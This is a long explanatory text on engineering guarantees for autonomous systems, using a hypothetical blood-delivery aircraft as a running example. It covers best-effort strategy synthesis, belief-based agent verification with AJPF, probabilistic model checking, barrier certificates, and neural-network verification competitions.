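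Best effort does not require urgency either. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a robot building an arch from blocks beside a person who may help, do nothing or take blocks away. The robot has no winning strategy, since the person can always dismantle the arch. In their example run, the robot's best-effort strategy includes an idle turn, and the person removes a block that the robot then has to replace. The idle turn was allowed because success remained possible afterwards. A deadline in the goal limits such delays, but a best-effort strategy may still waste time that the robot later needs to meet the deadline.

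### What the theorems establish

Aminof and colleagues rely on an existing result that a best-effort strategy always exists. This needs proof because there can be infinitely many strategies, and for each one there might be a better one. The proof that De Giacomo and colleagues outline starts with any strategy and improves it history by history. Wherever another strategy would achieve a higher value, the construction switches to that strategy from there on. The limit of these changes achieves the best value at every history. However, a best-effort strategy doesn't guarantee success, because it only has to do as well as the situation allows. If both routes are certain to be closed, no strategy can make the delivery, so none dominates any other and even staying on the ground counts as best-effort.

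If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. A winning strategy succeeds against every permitted environment strategy, so no other strategy can dominate it, and it dominates any strategy that fails against at least one of them.

In the worst case, finding a best-effort strategy is as hard as ordinary synthesis, which looks only for a winning strategy and reports failure if there is none. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that they can be solved in time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas, and that they are as hard as any problem solvable within such time. If a formula of length n needed 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, lengthening it from 3 symbols to 5 would increase the number of steps from 256 to about 4.3 billion. The best upper bound that Aminof and colleagues could derive from earlier work was quadruply exponential.

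An engineer can therefore run best-effort synthesis from the start. If the starting state is in the winning region, the strategy that the program returns will force success. Otherwise, success cannot be forced, but the program still returns a usable strategy. The engineer should report which case applies, because the customer has a guarantee only in the first, even though the strategy may look much the same in both.

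### How large a problem the software can solve

In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) tested three symbolic implementations of best-effort synthesis, which represent large sets of states by logical formulas instead of listing each state. The test task was a binary counter. The environment sends requests to increase the counter, the system grants or ignores each one, and the goal is to set every bit to 1. The environment must at some point send at least K requests in a row, but the system may need more than K to reach the goal.

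The researchers tested three implementations on 100 versions, with up to 10 bits and K up to 10, on a laptop with a limit of 1,000 seconds per version. None solved a version with more than 8 bits. At 8 bits, two ran out of time once K reached 8, while the third solved every version and was orders of magnitude faster. The third implementation translates the assumption and the goal separately and uses one shared set of states for all the games. Translating the formulas took most of its time, and solving the helpful game took less than 10%. On some versions, it was faster than programs that look only for a winning strategy.

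The experiment supports the claim that best effort adds little computation to synthesis, but an 8-bit counter has only 256 values, so the result does not show that synthesis can handle a detailed model of an aircraft. The planning version scales better because it does not turn the whole model of the world into a formula. In the block-placing tests by De Giacomo and colleagues, the general method handled one object and at most six locations within 1,200 seconds, whereas the planning method handled one object and 1,000 locations. With six objects, the planning method handled at most 10 locations, because more objects make the goal formula longer, and the computation required is doubly exponential in the size of the goal but singly exponential in the size of the model.

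The planning method took 10–15% longer than solving the helpful game alone. A program that solved only the hostile game took 20–25% less time, but none of the test tasks had a winning strategy, which let that program stop early.

For the blood aircraft, engineers would probably have to divide the routes into a few dozen segments and the wind into a few levels. The answer would apply to this simplified model. If a segment is 500 m long, engineers could not tell from the model whether the aircraft stays 30 m from a person in that segment, so they would need another method to establish clearance.

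### Exceptional conditions and other decision-makers

A strategy that wins under normal conditions may behave badly outside them, because the definition of winning covers only the cases that the assumptions allow. Aminof and colleagues trace best-effort synthesis under assumptions to a 2020 paper they co-wrote, which addressed this problem by using two descriptions of the environment. The system must enforce its goal in expected conditions and do its best in exceptional ones. In the two-route case, the expected conditions might be that at least one route is open and that the hospital's message says which. The exceptional conditions might include days when the message does not arrive.

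Engineers can look for strategies that do better in exceptional conditions without weakening their guarantee for expected ones. If one strategy wins in all expected conditions, and another dominates it across a wider set that includes those conditions, the second must succeed everywhere the first does. It therefore also wins in all expected conditions.

The environment sometimes includes other software agents or people with their own goals. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) extends the definitions to several agents. In its example, a traveller wants an expense claim approved. Internal expenses go to a manager, who may approve or refuse, so the traveller cannot force approval that way. Customer-facing expenses go to a handler, whose goal is to approve well-documented claims. If the traveller may assume that the handler achieves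 this goal, submitting a well-documented claim as customer-facing is a winning strategy. Because the process does not check the classification, the same strategy also works for an internal trip. A review of a winning strategy should therefore examine how it achieves the goal, as well as whether it does.

### When chance decides the outcome

A hostile environment can spoil every landing attempt for ever, but real gusts are unlikely to do so. Researchers in automated planning, which is closely related to synthesis, use three kinds of plan that differ in how they treat uncertain outcomes:

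| Kind of plan | What it achieves | Landing example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Reaches the goal whatever the outcomes | Land at a courtyard pad that no permitted gust can affect |
| Strong-cyclic | May repeat steps, but the goal always remains reachable | Keep trying the rooftop pad, with no limit on attempts |
| Weak | Reaches the goal if the outcomes are favourable | Try the rooftop pad once |

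A strong plan is a winning strategy and a weak plan is a cooperative one. A strong-cyclic plan lies between them, and under suitable conditions it reaches the goal with probability 1. One such condition is that the chance of success does not shrink toward zero over repeated attempts. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this in *Beyond strong-cyclic* (2022) with an action that the system can repeat forever. If every attempt has a 1/3 chance of success, the action eventually succeeds with probability 1. If the chance is 1/3 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/27 on the third and so on, the chance of ever succeeding is only about 44%.

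A plan can also look strong-cyclic because the model leaves something out. If the model omits the aircraft's battery, the plan to keep trying appears to succeed with probability 1, but the plan is only weak when the battery limits the aircraft to three attempts.

When no plan can reach the goal with probability 1, the system can still follow a stochastic best-effort strategy. The 2022 paper classifies each history by whether a strategy then succeeds with probability 1, probability 0, or a probability in between. A stochastic best-effort strategy achieves the best available class after every history. For example, a gambler who is offered money that can be used only for one of two bets, with unknown odds, should accept it and place either bet.

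This classification is coarse. In one of the paper's examples, one action succeeds with probability 7/10 and another with probability 1/10, and both are best-effort, so a best-effort strategy need not maximize the probability of success. A strategy that does maximize it is always best-effort, but such a strategy may not exist. Suppose that a system can wait any number of steps before acting, and that its chance of success is 1/3 if it acts at once, 2/5 after one step, 3/7 after two, and so on towards 1/2. Waiting one more step always improves the chance, but the system fails if it never acts. A best-effort strategy still exists, since acting at any time gives some chance of success.

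Ignoring the exact probabilities makes this approach robust. Aminof and colleagues prove that a strategy with finite memory that is best-effort for one set of probabilities is also best-effort for every other set with the same possible outcomes. This holds if the possible outcomes depend only on the current state and the action, and if the probability of each possible outcome stays above some fixed minimum. An engineer who knows only what can happen can therefore treat all possible outcomes as equally likely, calculate the strategy with the highest probability of success, and know that it is best-effort for the real probabilities. Its success rate may still be poor. The engineer must also have the right list of outcomes, since a strategy that seems certain to succeed may not be if the list omits a way to fail.

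*Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) defines best effort by dominance instead. One strategy dominates another if its probability of success is at least as high under every assignment of probabilities considered, and higher under at least one. The paper proves that an undominated strategy exists when the assignments considered are all those compatible with a given list of possible outcomes. If the goal is in temporal logic and the probabilities meet conditions similar to those in the 2022 paper, a program can find an undominated strategy in doubly exponential time.

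The two definitions give different results when someone knows the probabilities. If the only set of probabilities considered has route A open 99.9% of the time and route B 1% of the time, route A dominates route B under the 2023 definition, and "best-effort" means "most likely to succeed". Under the 2022 definition, both routes remain best-effort. A customer who sees the term in a supplier's documents should therefore ask which definition the supplier used and what it assumed about the probabilities.

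### Choosing among policies with the same worst case

Engineers often know roughly how likely each outcome is, but not its exact probability. They may know, for example, that a gust spoils between 5% and 20% of attempts. A robust Markov decision process represents this knowledge as a set of possible probabilities for each transition between states. The usual method then looks for a policy, or strategy, with the best expected result under the worst probabilities in the set, though several policies may tie for best.

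Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and neither action reaches the rewarding state, so the usual method ranks them equally, even though the second action is better for every other value of ξ. They propose choosing, among the policies with the best worst case, one that no other policy dominates across the whole set of probabilities. They prove that such a policy always exists if the uncertainty in each state is independent of that in the others.

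The algorithm first finds all policies with the best worst-case result, then keeps those that do best under the most favourable probabilities. If several remain, it compares how quickly their results improve as the probabilities move away from the worst case. If necessary, it also compares how quickly their results decline as the probabilities move away from the best case.

The experiments used grids where a moving agent sometimes slips and stays where it is. For each direction, the agent could choose between an action with a fixed chance of slipping and another whose chance was no higher and might be lower. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing such models, chose the second action in 21% to 90% of states, depending largely on which action came first in the model. Adding the best-case step raised this to 100%. The step increased the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds in one setting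 on a grid with 10,000 states, and roughly doubled the 2-second running time on the smallest grids.

This is a sensible improvement because it doesn't reduce worst-case performance, but it only helps choose among policies whose worst cases are equally good. Suppose one policy delivers on time on 90% of flights in the worst permitted wind and 91% in ordinary wind, while another manages 89% and 99%. The method chooses the first, although the second would deliver more samples on time over a year of mostly ordinary weather. As a next step, Abate and colleagues suggest considering policies whose worst case is nearly as good as the best. How much worst-case performance to give up would then depend on how often the worst wind occurs and how much harm a late sample does, and the model includes neither.

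## Verifying that the system's decisions serve its goals

Synthesis produces a strategy for a simplified model, but the aircraft will run a program that engineers usually write by hand. They then need to know whether the program's choices serve the goals they gave it. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to check this exhaustively for one type of program. The method verifies what the system tries to do but not the effects of its actions.

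### A small reasoning component above the control system

The method suits a layered design. Control software handles continuous quantities such as position and speed, and an agent, a small program in the layer above, makes the high-level choices. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes an uncrewed aircraft in which the agent chooses a destination and the autopilot flies there. The agent acts again only if the destination changes or something goes wrong.

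Another component translates between the two layers. In a satellite, the control software might work with a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent receives only the fact "thruster broken". This translation makes an exhaustive check possible because the agent handles a short list of facts instead of pressures and positions, which can take infinitely many values.

Programmers build such an agent from beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a statement in the program's memory, such as "pad clear", and it may be wrong. Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals the agent is currently pursuing. Programmers also write plans, each with a trigger, conditions on the agent's beliefs, and a list of steps. For the blood aircraft, one plan might be: "when the goal is to deliver, and the beliefs include 'over the pad' and 'pad clear', descend, release the box and add the belief 'delivered'".

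### From facts to beliefs

Dennis and colleagues replace properties of the world with properties of the agent's beliefs. Here B means "the agent believes that":

| | Property of the world | Property of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | always (not bad) | always B(not bad) |
| Liveness | eventually good | eventually B(good) |

The sentence "the agent never believes that something bad happens" paraphrases the new safety property, but the formula is stricter. If the aircraft's camera is off, the agent has no belief about whether the landing pad is clear. This satisfies the sentence, because the agent never believes the pad is blocked, but it violates the formula, which requires the agent to believe the pad is clear. The engineer should therefore require that the aircraft descend only when it believes the pad is clear, because a rule against descending while it believes the pad is blocked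 would permit a blind landing.

The liveness property needs similar care, because an agent can acquire a belief without achieving anything. In one example, Dennis and colleagues check a program that controls a robot searching a nine-square grid for an earthquake survivor. They prove that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. But the program adds the belief that the robot is at a square just before commanding it to move there, so the proof would hold even if the wheels were jammed.

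Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for verifying beliefs anyway. The first is that nobody can model the real world precisely enough to say for certain what an action will do. The second is that people judge human pilots in much the same way. Aircraft certification usually assumes, without checking further, that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas engineers can examine an agent's choices in detail. They translated three of Britain's Rules of the Air into properties of beliefs and verified an agent against them. One property was that if the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance to taxi.

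They also want to distinguish a system that causes danger by mistake from one that chooses an option it believes to be dangerous. People under the aircraft are equally at risk in both cases, but engineers can use the distinction to decide whether to repair the sensors or the plans.

### The five steps

1. Write the agent, and list the information it can receive and the commands it can send.
2. Run a model checker, a tool that automatically explores every possible execution, on the agent with every combination of incoming perceptions. This establishes a property of the agent's choices.
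3. Write any assumptions about the environment as logical statements, and deduce further properties from them.
4. If the agent changes, return to step 1. If only the knowledge of the environment changes, revise step 3.
5. If there are several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by deduction.

The checker in step 2 is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which runs the agent's actual program instead of a model of it. Whenever the agent acts, a test environment chooses the next perceptions at random, and AJPF explores every possible choice.

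Dennis gives a small example in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later paper with the same title as the 2013 article. A robot has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow the path if it believes there is one. If the programmer has given the path plan priority, the robot behaves correctly in three of the four possible combinations but drives on when it detects both an obstacle and a path. Dennis reports that errors of this kind, where several things happen at once, are typical of what the method finds.

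The number of cases grows quickly. Four yes-or-no perceptions give 16 combinations, or 16³ = 4,096 possible sequences over three actions. Even checking all of these doesn't cover every possible timing. Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous in their satellite study, so perceptions change only when the agent acts. A check of the blood aircraft that made the same assumption would omit the case where someone steps onto the pad while the agent is still choosing a plan.

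### The satellite study

The satellites in this study fly in formation in low Earth orbit. Each one is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so the satellites must handle many faults themselves. Each satellite has thrusters on the x, y and z axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines. The agent requests a plan for reaching its place in the formation, carries it out, and switches fuel lines if one breaks. The researchers had tested the software in simulation and on physical hardware before they ran AJPF on a laptop.

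| What AJPF proved about one satellite | Thrusters that may break | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and plan execution succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
| If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| If planning and plan execution succeed, and switching fuel lines always cures a broken thruster, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | x | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

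An operator would want the last property for all three thrusters, since an agent that noticed a fault and did nothing would satisfy the weaker property above it. But including thrusters y and z made the problem too large to check in reasonable time.

These proofs depend heavily on their assumptions. The assumption "plan execution succeeds" means that if the agent executes a plan, it eventually believes it has reached its position, which is close to the conclusion being proved. Beyond this assumption, AJPF verifies that the agent requests the plan, executes it and responds properly to the result, whatever combination of perceptions it receives.

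Checking with AJPF still found cases that the earlier tests had missed, such as a thruster that breaks again after a repair, or a report of a new fault that arrives after the agent has abandoned the manoeuvre. The researchers added plans for both. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe another bug, found when a proof failed. A satellite asked to move while returning to its path could try to go to two places at once.

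### When the belief is false

Suppose AJPF has proved that the blood aircraft descends only when it believes the landing pad is clear. A porter is crouching behind a trolley on the pad, but the camera software fails to recognise a person, and the agent receives "pad clear". The aircraft descends onto the porter, and the proof is still correct because the aircraft believed the pad was clear.

If someone is on the pad in one approach in 50, and the camera software misses one person in 200, the aircraft descends towards somebody once in 10,000 approaches. The clearance requirement allows about one close approach per million flights, so with one approach per flight this is 100 times too many. To meet the limit, the software could miss only one person in 20,000, and the proof does not cover its miss rate. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees concern the system's decisions and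 not its external effects.

Two Amazon delivery drones crashed in December 2024 after faulty readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, indicated that they were on the ground, according to a Bloomberg report published in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The drones were flying in light rain at a test range in Oregon. One cut power to its propellers at 217 feet, and the other did the same four minutes later at 183 feet. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the accident investigators' record for one of the drones, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

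Stopping the propellers after landing is a sensible rule, and a check of decisions against beliefs would have approved it. Amazon's previous model also had two switches underneath that closed on contact with the ground, and it confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg such a backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the report misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the switches and that the newer drone was safer. Whether or not the switches would have helped, the fault lay in how the software formed the belief that the drone had landed, which AJPF would have taken as given.

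### Connecting beliefs to the world

The researchers begin their reply by making the assumptions explicit. Dennis and colleagues assume that the search robot believes it sees a person exactly when one is in its square, that its beliefs about its own position are correct, and that the person stays still. These assumptions imply that the robot really will find the person. If the person could move, the proof would fail, because the two could keep missing each other. Anyone who reads the theorem can see that it depends on this assumption, whereas an assumption inside a detailed simulation of the world is easy to overlook.

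Dennis and colleagues also leave verification of the control system to other methods. For a car's cruise control, other researchers had already proved that cars avoid collisions if they obey a rule based on a formula for safe distance. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. The two results cover the physics and the agent, but combining them requires the software to compute that belief correctly from its sensors.

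Finally, engineers can monitor the assumptions while the system operates. In one version of the cruise control, Dennis assumes that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. These assumptions reduced the check from 4,906 states to 1,677, and from 32 minutes 17 seconds to 8 minutes 22 seconds. Engineers can generate a monitor from the same description of the assumptions. When Dennis and her collaborators ran a simulation in which the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor detected the violation.

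Monitoring helps less with the porter. A monitor that receives only the camera software's output cannot check whether "pad clear" is correct. It would need another source of information that fails for different reasons, such as a pressure mat on the pad.

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, including Dennis and Fisher, write in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) that it is unclear how to verify that a system's internal picture of its environment is correct. The hospital can at least measure how often a single belief about a single pad is wrong.

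### Decisions from neural networks and language models

AJPF can only check a system if it can look up the system's beliefs and follow the branches of its program. It can do neither with a neural network that turns camera images directly into motor commands. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose one response, which is to have an explicit agent make the high-level decisions and use neural networks only for narrow jobs such as classifying images. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher says that verifying very large agents is likely to be infeasible. To keep the agent small, he would put planning software in the lower layers and have the agent choose among the plans that software produces.

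*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies a similar division to language models. The model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but an explicit layer must adopt, monitor and revise them by rule. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a looser arrangement called NatBDI, where beliefs and plans are in ordinary language and a language-inference model determines whether a plan's conditions follow from the beliefs. That would weaken the guarantee for the blood aircraft. If a member of staff writes "looks fine, ignore the cones", whether the landing rule is met depends on whether the model interprets this as "pad clear". A proof about the original plans also doesn't cover plans that a model writes during operation.

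Engineers can also check a language model's choices directly. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) start with a model of the environment, describe each reachable state to the language model, and record the action it chooses. The program Storm then calculates the exact probability of a bad outcome. Unlike the method of Dennis and colleagues, this one needs no beliefs and its results concern what happens, but they hold only within the environment model. It also requires fixed random seeds and a language model that keeps no memory between decisions.

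The tests used five small open models on toy tasks, where the completed checks covered between 4 and 691 states. In one task, the agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid without falling through holes in the ice. Four of the models fell in with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained network. The fifth never fell in, but it also never reached the goal, because it could visit only four states and any path to the goal covers at least seven squares.

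Far more capable models now exist, so those failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The method's running time matters more. One model took about a second per state, and another, which reasons at length before answering, took about 15 minutes. A problem with as many states as the largest satellite check would take about five hours with the first model and six months with the second.

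Another possibility is to infer a language model's beliefs and check its actions against them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for probabilities, decisions and bets about the same cases, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. They used some of the answers to infer a single degree of belief for each case, then used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

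Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that a small open model navigating a grid often had the relevant information but did not act on it. In three illustrative cases, the model moved in a direction that, when queried separately, it correctly reported as blocked. The researchers also estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action under its inferred beliefs and preferences. Reasoning before acting reduced the average loss from 0.47 to 0.27.

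The two studies used different models and tasks, so both findings may be right. Neither supports the kind of claim made using AJPF, that no execution breaks the rule. Even a strong correlation between inferred beliefs and actions gives only a rate, which somebody has to measure and which may change with the task. Leahy and colleagues describe verifying decisions by opaque AI as an unsolved problem. For now, the hospital could let a language model read staff messages and suggest routes, but it should keep the rule for descending in a small explicit agent and require a sensor to confirm that the pad is clear.

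## Calculating the probability of success from a model

If engineers can estimate how likely each outcome of each action is, a program can calculate how often an agent's decisions will end in a delivery, even before the aircraft has flown. This technique is called probabilistic model checking, and the programs Storm and PRISM from earlier examples use it. The hospital can't get this rate from a proof about the agent's decisions. The calculated rate is true of the model, but whether it is also true of the aircraft depends on what the engineers included in the model and what they left out.

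### From a model to a probability

The model is a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, however the system got there. Let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy can achieve from state s. Then:

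- V(s) = 1 if s is a goal state
- V(s) = 0 if nothing that can happen leads from s to the goal
- V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) in every other state

To compute the third line, the program multiplies the value of each possible next state s′ by the probability that action a leads to it, and adds the results. It does this for every action, and V(s) is the largest total.

Because the equation defines V in terms of itself, the program solves it by value iteration. It starts with an estimate of 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly applies the third line to every other state. After n rounds, the estimate is the best probability of reaching the goal within n steps. Allowing more steps never lowers this probability, so the estimates rise towards V without exceeding it. An engineer can therefore stop after any round and have a lower bound on the best policy's probability of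 success. To evaluate an existing controller, the program uses the controller's choices instead of taking the maximum.

Stopping value iteration early is dangerous when the "goal" is a harm, because it can understate the risk. Suppose a hovering drone has a 0.0005 chance of landing and a 0.0005 chance of crashing in each second, and otherwise keeps hovering. It eventually crashes with probability 1/2, but the first round of value iteration puts that probability at 0.0005. A program that stops as soon as a round changes the estimate by less than 0.001 would stop there. For harms, engineers need an upper bound, which they can get here by iterating downwards from 1.

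### Three landing attempts

Suppose the blood aircraft has enough charge for three landing attempts, and each succeeds with probability 0.9. "Landed" has the value 1 and "0 left" has the value 0, so:

- V(1 left) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- V(2 left) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- V(3 left) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999

The maximum matters when the aircraft has a choice. Suppose it could also try a car park where 95% of landings succeed, but each try there uses as much charge as two attempts on the roof. From "3 left", starting with the car park gives a probability of success of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995. Starting with the roof gives a higher probability, although the first try is less likely to succeed.

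A figure of 0.999 seems comfortable for a hospital that wants 99% of its samples on time. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumption | Calculation | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 | 1 − 0.1³ | 0.999 |
| The true chance per attempt may be as low as 0.8 | 1 − 0.2³ | At least 0.992 |
| The chance is 0.9, but fog on 5% of days defeats every attempt | 0.95 × 0.999 | About 0.949 |
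| The chance is 0.9, but only two attempts fit within the 30 minutes | 1 − 0.1² | 0.99 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, and the results differ because the assumptions differ. Fog lowers the probability of success the most because it makes all three attempts fail together, so the spare attempts don't help. An engineer may miss this even with accurate records. With fog on 5% of days, 85.5% of first attempts succeed (0.95 × 0.9), and an engineer who put that average into the original model would get 1 − 0.145³, or about 0.997. The model needs to include the weather in its state, so that "3 left, clear" and "3 left, fog" have different values.

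Working backwards from the 99% threshold shows that the assumption about fog deserves the most attention. Without fog, the chance of landing per attempt could fall to about 0.785 before fewer than 99% of flights landed. With a chance of 0.9 per attempt, fog on four days a year is enough to bring the share of flights that land below 99%. The hospital could keep the aircraft on the ground in fog, which would restore the probability of 0.999 for the flights that take off, but about 5% of its samples would have to travel some other way.

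### Allowing for uncertain probabilities

The robust Markov decision processes described earlier replace each exact probability with a range. To calculate a bound, the program takes the worst value in the range at every step:

V(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

If each attempt has a 0.8 to 0.95 chance of success, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is at least 0.992. This bound holds more generally than a calculation with a fixed 0.8, because the chance may vary between attempts and depend on earlier outcomes, as long as it stays at or above 0.8 given everything that has happened so far. A long gusty spell could violate even that condition, since two failed attempts would be evidence that the third will fail too.

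As Abate and colleagues explain, solving robust models is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. Engineers commonly assume that the uncertainty in each state is independent of that in the others, which makes the problem tractable. This assumption can make the bound too low. Suppose a west wind helps the aircraft on one leg and hinders it on the next, while an east wind does the reverse. The chance of staying on schedule is 0.98 on the helped leg and 0.9 on the other. Either wind gives 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88, for the whole trip. A program that treats the legs separately uses an unfavorable wind on both and gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

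A range also has to include the actual probability. To cover fog, the range for each attempt would have to extend down to 0, which would make the bound 0 as well. Adding fog to the model and giving its frequency a range is much better. If fog occurs on 3% to 7% of days and each attempt on a clear day succeeds with a probability of at least 0.8, the bound is 0.93 × 0.992, or about 0.92. How to get such ranges from data and what happens when the system keeps learning are separate questions.

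### A worst-case limit with a good average

Planning only for the worst case can waste good conditions, and planning only for the average can allow a disaster. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, look for strategies that keep within a strict limit in every case and do as well as possible on average within it. Their example is a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes:

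| Choice | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Bicycle | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Train, but go home and cycle after three delays | About 37.5 minutes | 58 minutes |

The car is fastest on average, but heavy traffic can make the commuter late. Under the best-effort policies of Abate and colleagues, which always choose the best worst case, the commuter would cycle every day. Bruyère and colleagues let the commuter choose a worst-case limit and use any slack beneath it, which is one way to decide how much worst-case performance to give up.

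The train, like the aircraft, gets three chances, each with a 90% probability of success. Because the commuter also has a bicycle, the 58-minute limit doesn't depend on these probabilities. If half of departures were delayed instead of a tenth, the average would rise to about 42 minutes, but the limit would stay at 58. The sheltered courtyard pad might be a similar fallback for the aircraft, provided that it stops trying the roof while it still has enough charge to reach the pad.

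This kind of strategy has to remember how many delays have occurred, whereas the best strategy for only the worst case or only the average needs just the current state. It is also harder to compute. Bruyère and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, and the running time of their algorithm grows with the value of the time limit.

### How much disturbance a strategy survives

A probability of success averages over everything that can happen, so it may not show how little it takes to ruin a plan. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) instead count disturbances, which doesn't require estimating how likely they are. A disturbance overrides the system's chosen action, for example when a gust pushes a drone sideways after its controller has commanded a climb. The breaking point of a strategy is the smallest number of disturbances that brings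 its probability of success below the required level. In the paper's example, a drone can reach its target in calm air whether it passes close to some trees or keeps its distance, but only the second route still works if there is a gust.

They count disturbances in two ways, which can give very different results for the aircraft. Suppose that a disturbance always makes a landing attempt fail and that the hospital requires a success rate of 0.99. With one disturbance, two undisturbed attempts remain, and the success rate is still 0.99. With two disturbances, only one undisturbed attempt remains and the rate falls to 0.9, so the worst-case breaking point is two disturbances.

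The second measure is the average number of disturbances per flight. Only one flight in 100 needs a third attempt. An opponent who spoiled only those attempts would cause an average of 0.01 disturbances per flight and lower the success rate to 0.99, so a slightly higher average is enough to break the requirement. The worst-case figure is more useful for judging a single flight, while the average is more useful for judging a year of flights.

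For a fixed strategy that depends only on the current state, computing the average takes polynomial time, while the worst-case method can take much longer. Both methods count a light gust and a motor failure as one disturbance each. Grover and colleagues leave weighting disturbances differently to future work, partly because assigning the weights requires detailed knowledge of the system.

### Certificates for continuous motion

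A model made of route segments is too coarse to establish clearance from people. For continuous motion, engineers can use a barrier certificate, which is a function B of the system's state with three properties:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state
- whenever B reaches 0, the controller prevents it from rising further, whatever the environment does within the assumptions

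The system can become unsafe only if B rises above 0, which the third property rules out, so there is no need to calculate the possible paths.

For example, suppose the aircraft is flying straight towards a person at v metres per second and is d metres away. It can always brake at 4 m/s², and the person may run towards it at up to 8 m/s, the limit assumed earlier. A suitable function is

B = 30 + (v + 8)²/8 − d.

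The middle term is the most that the gap can shrink while the aircraft slows, stops and reverses to 8 m/s. At 12 m/s this is 50 m, so the aircraft must start braking when the person is 80 m away. While it brakes, the middle term falls at v + 8 metres per second and the gap shrinks no faster, so B cannot rise. Once the aircraft is backing away at 8 m/s, the person cannot gain on it. If the position reading may be wrong by 2 m, the aircraft must start braking at 82 m. The argument holds whatever the person does within the speed limit, so it requires no prediction of their movements, but it fails if a gust weakens the braking.

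When chance affects the motion, engineers can use a supermartingale, a function whose average value never increases from one step to the next. If the function is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, its starting value is an upper bound on the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe. A starting value of 0.001 therefore means that this probability is at most one in 1,000.

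Finding a suitable function is usually the hard part. For complicated systems, engineers can train a neural network to serve as the certificate, but they must then prove that the network has the required properties.

### What neural-network verifiers can prove

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that every input in the set produces an acceptable output, or to find one that doesn't. Most verifiers calculate a range of possible values for each neuron. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1 and two neurons that both copy it, and outputs the difference between them. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the two ranges can show only that it is between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range in half and treating each half separately narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. Verifiers keep splitting until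 the bounds are tight enough or time runs out.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest between 13 such tools on 3,618 problems. The networks varied enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools tried to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate is valid throughout a bounded space with two to six variables |
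| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice, over ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays correct if between one and all 150,528 input values change slightly |

The contest sets particular problems, so including a large network does not mean that the tools can prove everything about it. Analysing changes to one pixel of a huge network's input may be easier than analysing changes to every pixel of a small network's input. Even a network with 138 million parameters is tiny compared with the largest language models, which have hundreds of billions or more.

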